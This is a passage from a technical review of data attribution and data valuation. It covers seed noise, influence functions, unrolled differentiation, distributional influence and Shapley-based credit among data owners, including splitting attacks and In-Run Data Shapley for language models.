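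Their measurements also show how much the noise depends on the task. For an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the variance due to the seed was 3.43 times the variance due to which half of the data the model saw. The ratio was only 0.19 for BERT and 0.39 for GPT-2, two small language models that they fine-tuned from fixed pretrained weights. Reducing the seed variance to a tenth of the data variance would take 35 runs per subset for the image classifier, two for BERT and four for GPT-2.

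Subtracting seed noise can fail when there is too little signal. *Measured or Real?* (2026) examines scores for how hard individual CIFAR-100 images are to learn, averaged over two seeds. It estimates what share of the differences between images would reappear with a new seed. Some estimates were near or below zero, with a lowest value of −0.06. Using such estimates to correct a correlation can give impossible results, and the paper treats leaving the correlation uncorrected as a legitimate outcome.

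### Ten sources instead of 2,000 images

Rankings of whole sources should be more stable than the rankings of single images that Wang and Jia studied. With ten owners, an analyst can train all 1,023 models instead of sampling orderings. If the seed again moves each score independently by 1 point, the noise in a Shapley share has a standard deviation of 0.19 points. For a model that reaches 60 points above chance, the average share is 6 points, so the noise is about 3% of the average share. The Banzhaf value would reduce the noise to 0.06 points, but few decisions would need that precision. Owners with nearly equal shares could still change places in the ranking.

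Recent multi-seed tests on language models compare whole corpora instead of calculating Shapley values. In *ReScraper* (2026), 400-million-parameter models trained on one cleaned web corpus scored 0.154 on average over five seeds, against 0.142 for another, and the worst run on the first corpus beat the best run on the second. Stability can also depend on the test. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), adding a synthetic source to the training of a three-billion-parameter model raised its average score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points across three seeds, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared 25 corpora and found that small models' scores predicted the better of two corpora more reliably on tests where seed noise was low or the corpora's scores were far apart.

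The random selection of training data can matter about as much as the training seed. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), researchers varied the two separately for models of 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters. Over three data selections, the standard deviation of the average score was at most 0.56 percentage points, of the same order as the variation between training seeds.

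## Single training examples: influence as a distribution over runs

A whole corpus can change a language model's scores by more than the random seed does, but a single training example rarely can. Measuring the influence of a million examples by leave-one-out would take a million extra training runs, and the seed would affect every comparison. Researchers have therefore developed formulas that use models trained on the full data to estimate the effect of removing an example. Some also estimate how the removal changes the distribution of models that training might produce.

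### Estimating a removal without retraining

An influence function estimates the effect of a removal by calculus. Suppose that training minimises the sum of the losses on all the examples, where a loss measures the model's error on one example. The analyst multiplies example k's loss by a factor, and asks how the best weights move as the factor falls slightly below 1. At the minimum, the gradients of all the losses cancel. With less emphasis on k they no longer do, so the weights shift until the gradients balance again. Extending this shift in a straight line until the factor reaches 0 gives

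θ(without k) ≈ θ + H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(k),

where θ stands for the trained weights, ∇ℓ(k) for the gradient of example k's loss, and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of a measured output, such as the loss on a test question, gives the estimated change in that output.

A model with a single weight fits the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by least squares. The best weight is their mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers it to 2.5, a change of −1.5. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, the Hessian is 5 and the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the influence function predicts a change of −6/5 = −1.2. The prediction is too small in magnitude because it uses the Hessian of 5, which falls to 4 when the 10 is removed.

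The derivation assumes that training reaches a single best solution and that H has an inverse. Neural networks have many minima, and their weights can move in some directions without changing the loss, so H often has no inverse. Analysts usually apply damping, which adds a small constant to H's diagonal. For large networks they also approximate H, for example with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the matrix from smaller ones.

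Unrolled differentiation follows the actual training run instead. Alongside the weights, the analyst keeps a vector r, which starts at zero and estimates how different the weights would be without example k. At each update, r becomes

r − η H(batch) r + (η/B) ∇ℓ(k),

where η is the step size, B is the number of examples in the batch, and H(batch) is the Hessian of the batch's average loss. The last term applies only when k is in the batch, and reverses the push that k gave the weights. The middle term accounts for how the update shrinks or enlarges differences from earlier steps. At the end, θ + r is the estimate. For the five numbers, with all of them in every batch, r converges to −1.2, the same as the influence function.

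This method needs no matrix inverse and doesn't assume training has finished, but each example or group needs its own r. It also describes only the run the analyst followed.

### Ten runs with and without each image

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much leave-one-out influence varies between runs. They trained small networks with two convolutional layers on two small datasets. One had 150 training images and 900 test images of three handwritten digits from MNIST. The other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks on each full training set and ten on each version with one image removed. They saved each network after each of its last five passes through the data, which gave 50 models for every full or reduced training set.

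For each pair of a training image and a test image, they subtracted the test loss of every model trained with the image from that of every model trained without it. They then used a t-test to check whether the average of these 2,500 differences was distinguishable from zero. These are the mean p-values over all pairs of images:

| Dataset | Initial weights vary | Only batch order varies |
|---|---|---|
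| Three-class MNIST | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.692 | 0.487 |

An appendix lists 0.623 instead of 0.487 for what appears to be the same experiment. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that noise often hides the influence of a single image, and that initial weights cause more of the noise than batch order does. They advised practitioners to trust attributions only for the rare pairs with little noise.

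The t-test is seriously flawed because it divides the variance of the differences by 2,500, as though they were independent, when they come from only 50 models on each side. Suppose all the runs are independent and the test loss has a standard deviation of σ between models. The formula then gives a standard error of 0.028σ, but the correct figure is 0.2σ if the 50 models on each side are independent and 0.45σ if the five models saved from each run are nearly identical. The standard error would therefore be 7 to 16 times too small and the p-values far too low. If no image had any influence, the mean p-value would be between 0.04 and 0.09 instead of 0.5.

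Most of the published means are much higher than that. In 12 of the 18 leave-one-out experiments in the appendix, the mean is above 0.5, higher than a correct test should give even with no influence. This is probably because the runs were not independent. Nguyen and colleagues started the runs with and without an image from the same sets of initial weights, so much of the seed's effect cancels in the average difference, but it remains in the variance over all 2,500 pairs. If the losses of matched runs have a correlation above roughly 0.98 to 0.996, this effect outweighs that of the wrong divisor, and the p-values are too high.

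The p-values can thus be too high or too low, by an amount that depends on a correlation that probably differs between experiments. This weakens both the comparison between initial weights and batch order and the finding that larger networks had higher p-values. A sounder test would average the five saved models in each run, take the difference between matched runs, and apply a t-test to the ten differences. Even a correct p-value depends on the number of runs, so the standard deviation of the influence divided by its mean would be a better measure of noise.

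Nguyen and colleagues also found that none of the approximate methods, including influence functions, gave average scores that correlated with average leave-one-out influence. Ten runs may have been too few to show a correlation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues made a similar comparison with a network that predicts the strength of concrete, using independent seeds for the original and retrained models. The correlation was near zero for single models but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds.

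The approximate scores are noisy too, because they vary from one trained model to the next. Averaging the scores from several models reduces this noise, and Vary and colleagues showed how to predict the benefit before training them all. Using two models, or five for the noisiest method, they predicted the correlation that a larger set of models would achieve in retraining tests. Their predictions were within 0.008 of the measured values.

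### Changes in the mean and in the spread

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the comparison as one between two distributions. Let X be a measured output of a model trained on the full data with a random seed, and Y the same output when an example is missing. They define three kinds of influence:

- Mean influence is E[X] − E[Y].
- Variance influence is Var(Y) − Var(X), so it is positive when removing the example makes the output less consistent.
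- Wasserstein influence is a distance between the two distributions. For a single output, one can estimate it by sorting equal numbers of X and Y values, pairing them in order, and taking the root mean square of the gaps.

Suppose the output X is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and stays normal when either of two examples is removed. The Wasserstein influence of each example is then √((change in mean)² + (change in standard deviation)²).

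| Removed example | Mean of Y | Standard deviation of Y | Mean influence | Variance influence | Wasserstein influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Q | 10.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 15 | 3.0 |

P matters more to the average output, but Q matters more to the distribution as a whole.

Variance influence is an example's effect on the spread of the output. It is easily confused with contribution variance, which is the spread of the example's effect. Here the variance influence is 15, but if the runs with and without Q use independent seeds, the difference Y − X has a variance of 1 + 16 = 17. If they share seeds, that variance could be as low as 9, when the two outputs are perfectly correlated. Comparing the distributions of X and Y doesn't require pairing each run that included Q with one that didn't.

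Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate these quantities without retraining:

1. Train several models on the full data with different seeds, and record the output of each.
2. For each model, use unrolled differentiation to estimate how its output would shift if the example were missing, and add the shift to the output.
3. Compare the original outputs with the shifted ones, using the chosen kind of influence.

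If m is a model's output and s is its estimated shift, the predicted variance influence is

Var(m + s) − Var(m) = 2 Cov(m, s) + Var(s).

A shift that is the same for every model changes the mean but not the spread. Removing an example reduces the spread only if models with high outputs tend to shift down relative to the others, by enough to outweigh the variance of the shift, Var(s).

Their clearest demonstration is a regression with one input variable. Removing training point x30 causes the largest shift in the average prediction at a chosen test input. Removing x31 shifts that average only modestly but makes the predictions differ much more between runs, so x31 has the largest Wasserstein influence. Ranking points by mean influence would understate x31's importance.

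On UCI Concrete, a public dataset of concrete mixtures and their strength, the researchers removed a chosen subset of the training data and retrained the network many times. Their predicted distribution was closer to the retrained models' outputs than the original distribution was, in both mean and Wasserstein distance. On MNIST, they used influence functions instead of unrolled differentiation to pick examples whose removal was predicted to reduce the variance while hardly changing the mean, and retraining confirmed this.

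They also took 20 random subsets of each dataset, each containing a tenth of the data, and trained 50 models without each subset to rank the subsets by how much their removal changed the output. The top two subsets by mean influence and the top two by variance influence overlapped by an average of 8% on the concrete data and 11% on MNIST. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%. Part of the disagreement must be estimation error, because a variance estimated from 50 normally distributed outputs has a relative standard error of about 20%. The overlap between mean and Wasserstein influence was 47% on the concrete data and 54% on MNIST.

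The MNIST demonstration makes influence functions look better than they are. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested different methods for ranking the 20 subsets by variance influence, only unrolled differentiation did well. An analyst who wants to know which data makes a model's behaviour inconsistent would therefore need unrolled differentiation, which takes more computation, or retraining.

### When influence functions match unrolled differentiation

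Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, after long enough training, unrolled differentiation gives the influence-function formula plus an unspecified movement in flat directions, where the loss doesn't change. The loss can have many minima, and the formula is evaluated at the one each run reaches. An analyst can therefore train models with several seeds and shift each by its own influence function to get approximate samples from the distribution of models trained without the example.

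The proof needs several conditions:

- The gradients and second derivatives are bounded and change smoothly, and the weights and their estimated shifts stay bounded.
- The step sizes shrink toward zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
- The run ends at a local minimum, and idealised training paths that start near the minima converge quickly enough.
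- The removed example's gradient has no component in the flat directions, and the curvature in all other directions stays above some positive number.

These conditions are weaker than requiring a single minimum, but they describe a limit that real training may not approach. In a test on the concrete data, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training. Movement in the flat directions hardly affected the predictions. But developers usually stop training a large language model well before it reaches a minimum, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the error at that point.

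A second theorem replaces training with a simple probability distribution in which weights with lower loss are more likely. As the distribution concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss, the influence function becomes the best small shift for turning the original distribution into the one obtained without the example. This result requires the removed example to have the same loss at all the lowest-loss weights, so it excludes examples that determine which of several equally good solutions the model learns. Such examples could have a large effect on the spread.

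### Sampling around one trained model

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, also start from a distribution that favours weights with a low loss. Let E[m] be the average of an output m over this distribution, and multiply example i's loss by a factor b. Differentiating the average with respect to b, at b = 1, gives

dE[m]/db = −Cov(ℓ(i), m).

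If weights that give example i a high loss also tend to give a high value of m, putting more emphasis on the example lowers the average of m. When m is the loss on a test question, this means the example helps the model answer the question. The formula doesn't require the inverse Hessian, and it agrees with the ordinary influence function for well-behaved models with plenty of data.

Sampling from the full distribution is impractical for a large network, so Kreer and colleagues sample near one trained model. They start at its weights and repeatedly take a small gradient step on a random batch, pull the weights back toward the starting point, and add random noise. At each step they record the loss on every training example of interest and on every test question. They estimate an example's influence on a question as the covariance between the two losses across steps.

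In the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open language models, the method linked individual words to translations and synonyms, such as "She" to the French "elle", "3" to "three" and "objectives" to "goals". These links are plausible, but they do not show that removing the text would change the model as predicted. For the largest models, the method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at scoring 400 training passages against 18 questions. EK-FAC requires a lot of initial computation, which matters less when there are many questions.

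The Bayesian method is fast on large language models, but Kreer and colleagues tested its accuracy on a much smaller one, with 14 million parameters. They fine-tuned this model on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia passages and compared the resulting losses with each method's predictions. The Bayesian method was the least accurate of the three, with an average correlation of 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a simple comparison of gradients. Its figure was the best from a wide search over settings. Kreer and colleagues blamed the difficulty of sampling from language models and expected better samplers to close the gap.

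It did about as well as EK-FAC on CIFAR-10, but all the methods' scores rose and fell together when the researchers repeated the experiment with new seeds. They suggested that either the test is unreliable or influence functions miss the real effects of removing data. Seed noise is a simpler explanation, because they trained only one network on each subset. Vary and colleagues measured a ratio of seed variance to data variance of 3.43 for this type of network and dataset. At that ratio, even a perfect method would have a correlation of only 1/√(1 + 3.43), or about 0.48, in the standard test.

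Kreer and colleagues describe their method as a special case of distributional attribution that estimates a shift in the mean. But the distribution covers only weights near one trained model, and its spread depends on the sampler's settings. Retraining with other seeds would produce a different spread, so an auditor could not use this one as a contribution variance.

The calculation works at any point in training, and Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used it to follow influence over time in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They trained a small network to learn the features of animals and plants. Early on, when the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn about "sparrow". Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, "dog" worsened its predictions for "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" showed a similar pattern.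 Influence therefore depends on the stage of training as well as the seed, and an attribution should include the checkpoint it describes.

A range around an influence score can also measure sensitivity to changes in the data distribution instead of variation across repeated training runs. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, calculated how far a score could move if the distribution of training data shifted by up to a stated distance. On CIFAR-10, they could guarantee the order of 68.7% of the pairs they ranked. For neural networks, the guarantee relies on an approximation around one set of trained weights, so it does not cover a change of seed.

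### No coalitions and no total to divide

All of these methods estimate the effect of removing data from the full training set, and none averages over smaller coalitions. If the output is accuracy, an owner's mean influence is its expected leave-one-out value. In the earlier three-owner example, A's expected leave-one-out value is 6 and its Shapley value is 18. Averaging over more seeds would give a more precise estimate of the 6, but would not move it closer to 18.

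The scores also don't add up to the model's utility. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the individual examples' losses sum to zero, so their influence-function estimates also sum to zero, whatever output is measured. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the predicted changes in the mean from removing each number are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −1.2. These show which way each number pulls the mean, but they sum to zero, so they don't divide a total among the numbers. A penalty on large weights during training would change the sum but wouldn't make it equal the utility.

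Variance and Wasserstein influence are even less suitable as shares. Wasserstein influence is never negative, so it can't distinguish a source that makes dangerous advice more common from one that makes it rarer. Neither measure is additive. For example, if removing an example raises one score by 1 and lowers another by 1 in every run, its Wasserstein influence is 1 on each score but 0 on their sum.

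Mean influence could be one step in a Shapley calculation, because an owner's mean influence within a coalition is the owner's expected marginal contribution to the coalition's other members. Unrolled differentiation could estimate the influence of every member of a coalition from the same training runs, so the analyst would not need a separate set of runs leaving out each member.

The analyst would still have to train models on many coalitions, and a linear estimate becomes less reliable as the removed share of the data grows. When the model is a simple mean, the influence function understates the true effect of removing a group by a fraction equal to the group's share of the data. This error is negligible for one example in a million but is a third for an owner who supplied a third of the records. Neural networks may not follow this rule, so the analyst would have to check the estimates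 for large owners by retraining without their data.

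## Thousands of data owners: small values and the effect of splitting a source

In a market with thousands of owners, few supply close to a third of the records. As with single images, the average share shrinks as the number of owners grows, but seed noise may not shrink. How fast an owner's share shrinks depends on what their data adds and on who counts as one owner.

### How a share shrinks as owners join

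*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) studies one owner, i, whose n(i) records stay the same as other owners join. The other owners' datasets are drawn independently from a population of possible datasets, which have n̄ records on average and a fixed maximum size. These datasets can come from several types of owner, such as children's hospitals and cancer centres.

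The utility has a special form. A function turns each record into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the dataset. The utility is a smooth function F of that average. The main part of owner i's share then follows in four steps:

1. Let μ(S) be the average for a coalition S with n(S) records. When owner i joins, the average moves toward i's own average, μ(i), by the fraction n(i)/(n(S) + n(i)) of the distance between them.
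2. For a small move, the change in utility is roughly the slope of F times the move, or n(i)/(n(S) + n(i)) × ∇F(μ(S)) · (μ(i) − μ(S)).
3. A large coalition of k owners has about k n̄ records, and its average is close to the population's average, μ\*. Owner i therefore adds about n(i) c(i)/(k n̄), where c(i) = ∇F(μ\*) · (μ(i) − μ\*).
4. The Shapley value gives each coalition size from 0 to I − 1 the same weight, 1/I, where I is the number of owners. Averaging over the sizes from 1 upward gives the leading term,

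Θ(i) = ( n(i) c(i) / n̄ ) × ( 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1) ) / I.

The first-order signal c(i) is positive if shifting the mix of data toward owner i's would raise the utility, and zero if owner i's data differs from the rest only in ways that don't affect the utility. The sum of fractions is close to log I + 0.58, so an owner's share shrinks in proportion to (log I) / I when c(i) is non-zero. Tamine and colleagues proved that the exact Shapley value differs from the leading term by at most a constant divided by I, on average over the other owners' datasets.

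The table shows the scale for an owner with an average-sized dataset and a signal of 1. The last column assumes that the noise in a single repetition stays the same, so the number of repetitions needed to detect the share is inversely proportional to the square of its size.

| Owners | Leading term | Repetitions needed, relative to 100 owners |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.052 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0075 | 48 |
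| 10,000 | 0.00098 | 2,800 |

Noise from the training seed could plausibly stay constant as the number of owners grows, because the seed's effect on a model's score depends little on how many owners supplied the data. For noise from sampling the orderings, that assumption is too pessimistic. In a large market most coalitions are large, so an owner adds little to them and its marginal contributions vary less.

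The leading term also helps explain contribution variance in large markets. The product n(i) c(i) is a sum of scores, one for each of the owner's records. The other owners' draws affect only the remainder, so their influence becomes small relative to the share. A fresh sample of owner i's own records changes the sum, and adding more owners does not average out that change. Suppose hospital i draws 500 independent records whose scores have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of its leading term is then 1/(0.1 × √500) ≈ 45% of its mean, whether the market has 100 owners or 100,000.

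### Where the total credit goes

The utility in this theory depends on the mix of the data but not on its amount, so a hundred records and a million records with the same average have the same utility. But most models improve with more data, especially when they have little. The theory's assumption comes closest to holding when data is plentiful and the developer trains for a fixed number of steps, because adding a source then changes the mix of data used in training but not the amount.

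A second limitation is that the owners' leading terms add up to almost nothing in a large market. Each term measures a difference from the population average, so the positive and negative terms largely cancel. The shares must add up to the full utility, so nearly all of the net total lies in the remainder.

For example, suppose that 1,000 owners each hold the same number of records, and that a coalition's utility is the average quality of its records, or zero if it has no data. Half the owners have an average quality of 0.6 and a signal of 0.1, and the other half have an average quality of 0.4 and a signal of −0.1.

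| | Better half | Worse half | Total over all owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading term | 0.00075 | −0.00075 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.00125 | −0.00025 | 0.5 |

Each exact share is an equal part of the total, 0.5/1,000, plus approximately the leading term. The equal part shrinks as 1/I and the leading term as log I / I, so the leading term eventually becomes much larger than the equal part, but very slowly. In this game, the leading term's relative error would fall to 10% only with about 3 × 10²¹ owners. The leading term is better for comparing owners than for estimating a single share, because the equal part is the same for everyone and cancels in the difference between two shares.

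Tamine and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data. They created four types of owner, each with 12 possible records described by 30 numbers, and gave every owner between 1 and 50 records. The owner under study had 50 records of the type farthest from the population average. The utility rose in exactly the direction in which that owner differed from the rest, which guaranteed a clear signal. They compared the leading term with estimates from permutation sampling, stratified sampling and an approximation called DU-Shapley, using between 50 and 3,500 owners and 30 repetitions. All three estimates came closer to the leading term as the number of owners grew, and permutation sampling did so faster than the predicted rate of 1/log I.

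Permutation and stratified sampling are unbiased, so their convergence supports the theorem. Tamine and colleagues propose using the leading term as a benchmark for estimators, but the experiment is less convincing for this purpose because they measured each estimator's distance from the leading term instead of from the exact value. By that measure, an exact calculation in the quality game would have an error of 67%.

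### DU-Shapley: random records in place of coalitions

Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues (2024), in *DU-Shapley*, designed their approximation for whole datasets. To value one owner among I, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Pool the records of all the other owners.
2. For each k from 0 to I − 1, draw as many records from the pool as k average-sized owners would hold.
3. Measure the utility of each draw with and without the valued owner's data, and average the I differences.

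This requires training nearly 2I models per owner. Valuing 100 owners would take about 20,000 models, whereas an exact calculation would take more than 10³⁰.

The method is exact if all the owners sample the same source, their datasets are equally large, and utility depends only on the number of records. A random draw of the right size then has the same utility as a real coalition. Garrido-Lucero and colleagues proved that when the sizes differ, the error with I owners is at most proportional to log I / I, with a constant that grows with the spread of the sizes. The average share shrinks faster, as 1/I, so this bound does not guarantee a small error relative to the share. Tamine and colleagues proved that the relative error goes to zero when utility depends only on the mix of data.

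Garrido-Lucero and colleagues compared the estimates with exact Shapley values on six datasets, for 10 and 20 owners. DU-Shapley had the smallest error in all 12 cases. Permutation sampling with as many orderings as owners had a mean squared error 1.4 to 15 times as large.

The errors were still large compared with the shares. On the Adult census data with ten owners, DU-Shapley's mean squared error of 0.002 corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the average share can't exceed 10 points. Exact calculation is better for so few owners.

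Computing exact values for 100 owners was infeasible, so the researchers tested whether the estimates could identify datasets with wrong labels in one image collection and two text collections. In the 15% setting, where these datasets were easier to spot, DU-Shapley had F1 scores of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.32, compared with 0.25, 0.20 and 0.28 for permutation sampling and 0.16 to 0.19 for random guesses. These results show that the ranking is informative, but not that any owner's share is accurate.

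Garrido-Lucero and colleagues warn that DU-Shapley may work poorly when a few owners have far more data than the rest. Suppose nine owners have 100 records each and a tenth has 10,000. When DU-Shapley values one of the smaller owners, it represents a coalition of one other owner by 1,200 records, the average size of the other nine. In eight cases out of nine, the real coalition would have only 100 records, and the valued owner would probably add much more to it. Random draws also blend all the sources, so they never produce a coalition that consists of a single source, such as a children's hospital.

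### One source under several names

All these calculations take the list of owners as given. Suppose that A and B each hold two equal blocks of data from the same source, and that a model trained on one, two, three or four blocks reaches a utility of 32, 48, 56 or 60. By symmetry, each owner's share is 30. B then registers its two blocks under separate names, without changing any data. A now has three possible positions, all equally likely:

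| A's position | A adds |
|---|---|
| Before both of B's blocks | 48 |
| Between them | 24 |
| After both | 12 |
| Average | 28 |

A's share falls to 28, and B's two names together receive 32. Before the split, A joined either first or last, which was worth 30 on average. After the split, A can also join between B's two blocks, which is worth only 24 because B's first block causes most of the drop in what A can add. If A also splits its data in two, both owners return to 30, so honest owners would have a reason to split their data too.

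Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They proved that splitting a group raises its expected combined share when all the records come from the same distribution and the average utility U(s) of s records satisfies

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0.

In words, the benefit of another record may fall quickly at first, but its fall must slow as more records are added. Learning curves often have this shape.

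Some behaviours do not follow such a curve. If a behaviour worth 60 points appears only when the model is trained on at least three of the four blocks, A and B again get 30 points each, but splitting B's data reduces B's combined share to 20. In an audit of a harmful behaviour, an owner could therefore lower its apparent responsibility by splitting its data.

### Adding up the values of single records

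Lee and colleagues propose to treat every record as a player and to define a group's value as the sum of its records' Shapley values. They proved that this is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

- **Null player:** a group receives nothing if none of its records, alone or together, ever changes the utility.
- **Symmetry:** two groups of equal size receive the same value if their records can be paired so that swapping partners never matters.
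- **Linearity (additivity) and efficiency:** these carry over from the ordinary Shapley value, with groups as the players.
- **Faithfulness:** a group's value stays the same when the other records are grouped differently.

The proof starts with every record as its own group, in which case the first four axioms give the ordinary Shapley values. If we then merge some records into one group, the other records keep their values by faithfulness. By efficiency, the merged group's value is therefore the sum of its members' earlier values. In the example with four blocks, each block is worth 15, and B receives 30 whether it uses one name or two.

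To calculate a group's value, Lee and colleagues multiply the utility of the full dataset by the group's share of the records. They then add a correction for each sample size, based on whether a random sample gets better or worse when a record from the group replaces one from outside it. If the group is a fixed fraction of the data, the number of utility evaluations grows only slightly faster than the number of records. This method needs far fewer evaluations than estimating every record's value separately, but a corpus of a million documents would still require training more than a million models.

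In their main demonstration, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 30 logos from each of four brands. The utility was the likelihood the model assigned to 20 generated logos of a given brand, and they converted the values into royalty shares. When they split the Google and Sprite images into groups of 20 and 10, the ordinary Shapley calculation gave those two brands larger combined shares. Each even received more than Vodafone for images generated from a request for a Vodafone logo. The shares based on single images hardly changed.

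That stability follows from the definition, so the experiment tested only whether the estimates were precise enough to show it. There is little evidence on precision because Lee and colleagues ran the experiment once, with two samples for each size. One sample took nearly 30 hours on their hardware.

A second experiment shows that grouping can affect the results even when nobody is trying to gain from it. Lee and colleagues trained a regression on 350 diabetes patients and grouped them in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index. For each grouping, they added up the values of all the groups in the same age band. The young, the middle-aged and the old each ranked first under at least one grouping when the groups were given ordinary Shapley values, whereas the young always ranked first when each group's value was the sum of its patients' individual values.

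### Which unit to value

Garrido-Lucero and colleagues argued against valuing an owner by adding up the values of its single records. In their example, a model needs two records, x and y, to be of any use. One owner has x, another has y, and a third has two copies of y. The ordinary Shapley values of the three owners are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the spare copy adds nothing to the third owner's value. Adding up the values of single records gives 3/4, 1/12 and 1/6, which makes the third owner's value twice the second's even though they hold the same information.

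Copying can also increase an owner's payment. If two owners hold the same useful record, each receives half the credit. If one owner adds a second copy, that owner's share rises to two thirds under the record-level rule. Under the ordinary rule it would stay at half, unless the owner registered the second copy under another name. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a general defence against both copying and splitting remains an open problem. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that a participant in distributed training can inflate its attribution score without copying or splitting data, and without reducing the model's accuracy.

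Whether to treat owners or records as the players should depend on the decision being made. If a publisher can only license or withdraw its whole archive, a coalition with half the archive is not a real option, so the publisher is the natural player. If owners can register under as many names as they like, a payment rule based on those names is hard to defend. Adding up the values of each owner's records is safer, once duplicate records are removed.

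An auditor can prevent strategic splitting by fixing the list of sources before calculating anything, but still has to decide whether a web archive is one source or thousands of sites. This choice can change the shares substantially even when all the owners are the same size. If each of the 1,000 owners in the quality game holds 50 records, valuing single records and adding up the values for each owner would raise each better owner's share from 0.00125 to 0.00164 and lower each worse owner's share from −0.00025 to −0.00064.

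## Language models: valuing sources when few retrainings are affordable

Treating a web archive as one source keeps the list of owners short, but even a short list requires a lot of computation for a language model. An exact Shapley calculation needs a trained model for each non-empty coalition of sources, so nine sources require 511 models. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) still identifies the amount of computation as the obstacle to using the calculation in practice. Researchers avoid most of the retraining by dividing credit within a training run that took place anyway, combining models each tuned on one source, or calculating the shares with a much smaller model.

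### Credit within a single training run

A network is trained through many small updates. For each update, the developer adds up the gradients of the losses on a batch of examples, multiplies the sum by a step size η and subtracts the result from the weights. Wang and colleagues' method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats each update as a game whose players are the examples in the batch. A coalition's utility is the amount by which the loss on a chosen test text would fall if the update used only that coalition's examples. An example's value is the sum of its Shapley values over all updates, and a source's value is the sum of its examples' values.

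Because each update is small, the fall in loss is nearly linear in the update, and example z's credit for one step is approximately

η × ∇ℓ(test) · ∇ℓ(z).

An example therefore earns credit when its gradient points the same way as the test text's gradient. A more accurate, second-order version subtracts

(η²/2) × ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H G,

where H is the Hessian of the test loss and G is the sum of the gradients in the batch. This term reduces the credit of examples that push the model in the same direction as the rest of the batch.

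Suppose a model has one weight, w, which starts at 0. The test loss is (w − 1)²/2, and η is 0.5. Two owners each supply one record, and the records are identical and have the same loss as the test text. If both records are in one batch, the update moves w to 1 and the test loss falls from 0.5 to 0. The first formula gives each record 0.5, for a total of 1, which is twice the actual fall in loss. The second-order version gives each 0.25, which is exact here because the loss is quadratic.

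If the records are in separate batches, the first update lowers the loss by 0.375 and the second by 0.094, so the owner whose record came first receives four times as much credit for the same data. Each owner would receive an average of 0.234 over the two orders, which is also the Shapley value from training a separate model on each coalition. In this example, one training run gives the same information as one ordering in permutation sampling. Developers usually shuffle their data, so two large overlapping sources would share the credit almost equally. But a source that the developer adds only near the end of training gets little credit for anything the model has already learned from other sources.

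Each update's game starts from the weights the full run had reached, so a smaller coalition's utility, summed over the run, does not measure the performance of a model trained only on that coalition's data. The credits also cover only the immediate fall in loss, so a text that teaches the model grammar receives no credit if that grammar later helps the model learn from mathematics papers.

A direct calculation would need a separate gradient for every example. Wang and colleagues avoided computing these gradients. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the product of two vectors that ordinary training already produces, so the dot product of two gradients equals the product of two much smaller dot products. Training with the first formula was nearly as fast as ordinary training, and the second-order version took about twice as long. The error in the estimated change in loss at a single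 update was generally below 10% for the first formula and below 4% for the second-order version.

The largest test used GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters. The model trained for about four days on the Pile, a public text collection, with the copyrighted parts removed. When the test text was mathematical, papers from arXiv received a share of the value far above their share of the data. General web pages had positive values in the first few iterations, then negative ones, and ended near zero. In another run, on about 10 billion tokens, roughly 16% of the texts had negative values. A new model trained without them reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. The values are therefore useful for filtering data, but this test does not show whether each source received the right amount of credit.

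Wang and colleagues fix the batch order and every other random choice to match the original run, so repeating the valuation gives the same numbers. They present this stability as an advantage over retraining, but it follows from defining the values for a single run. A run with another seed would give different values, and they did not report how much the values would vary. The method suits questions about one particular model, provided that the developer chose the test text before training or saved enough checkpoints to approximate the values afterwards. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) calls the need for test data in advance one of the method's key limitations.

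The formulas above also assume plain gradient descent, while most developers of language models use Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight according to running averages of past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under Adam, the original scores had a correlation of only about 0.11 with the true contributions, although it also gives a figure of 0.74 for the same kind of comparison. The paper's version for Adam had a correlation above 0.99, and training with it ran at about 95% of normal speed.

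Ding and colleagues also concluded that the value of data depends on the optimiser, because Shapley values from retraining with plain gradient descent and with Adam had a correlation of only 0.058. This is weak evidence, since Wang and Jia found a rank correlation of 0.038 when they changed only the seed. A fair comparison would also need repeated valuations with the same optimiser.

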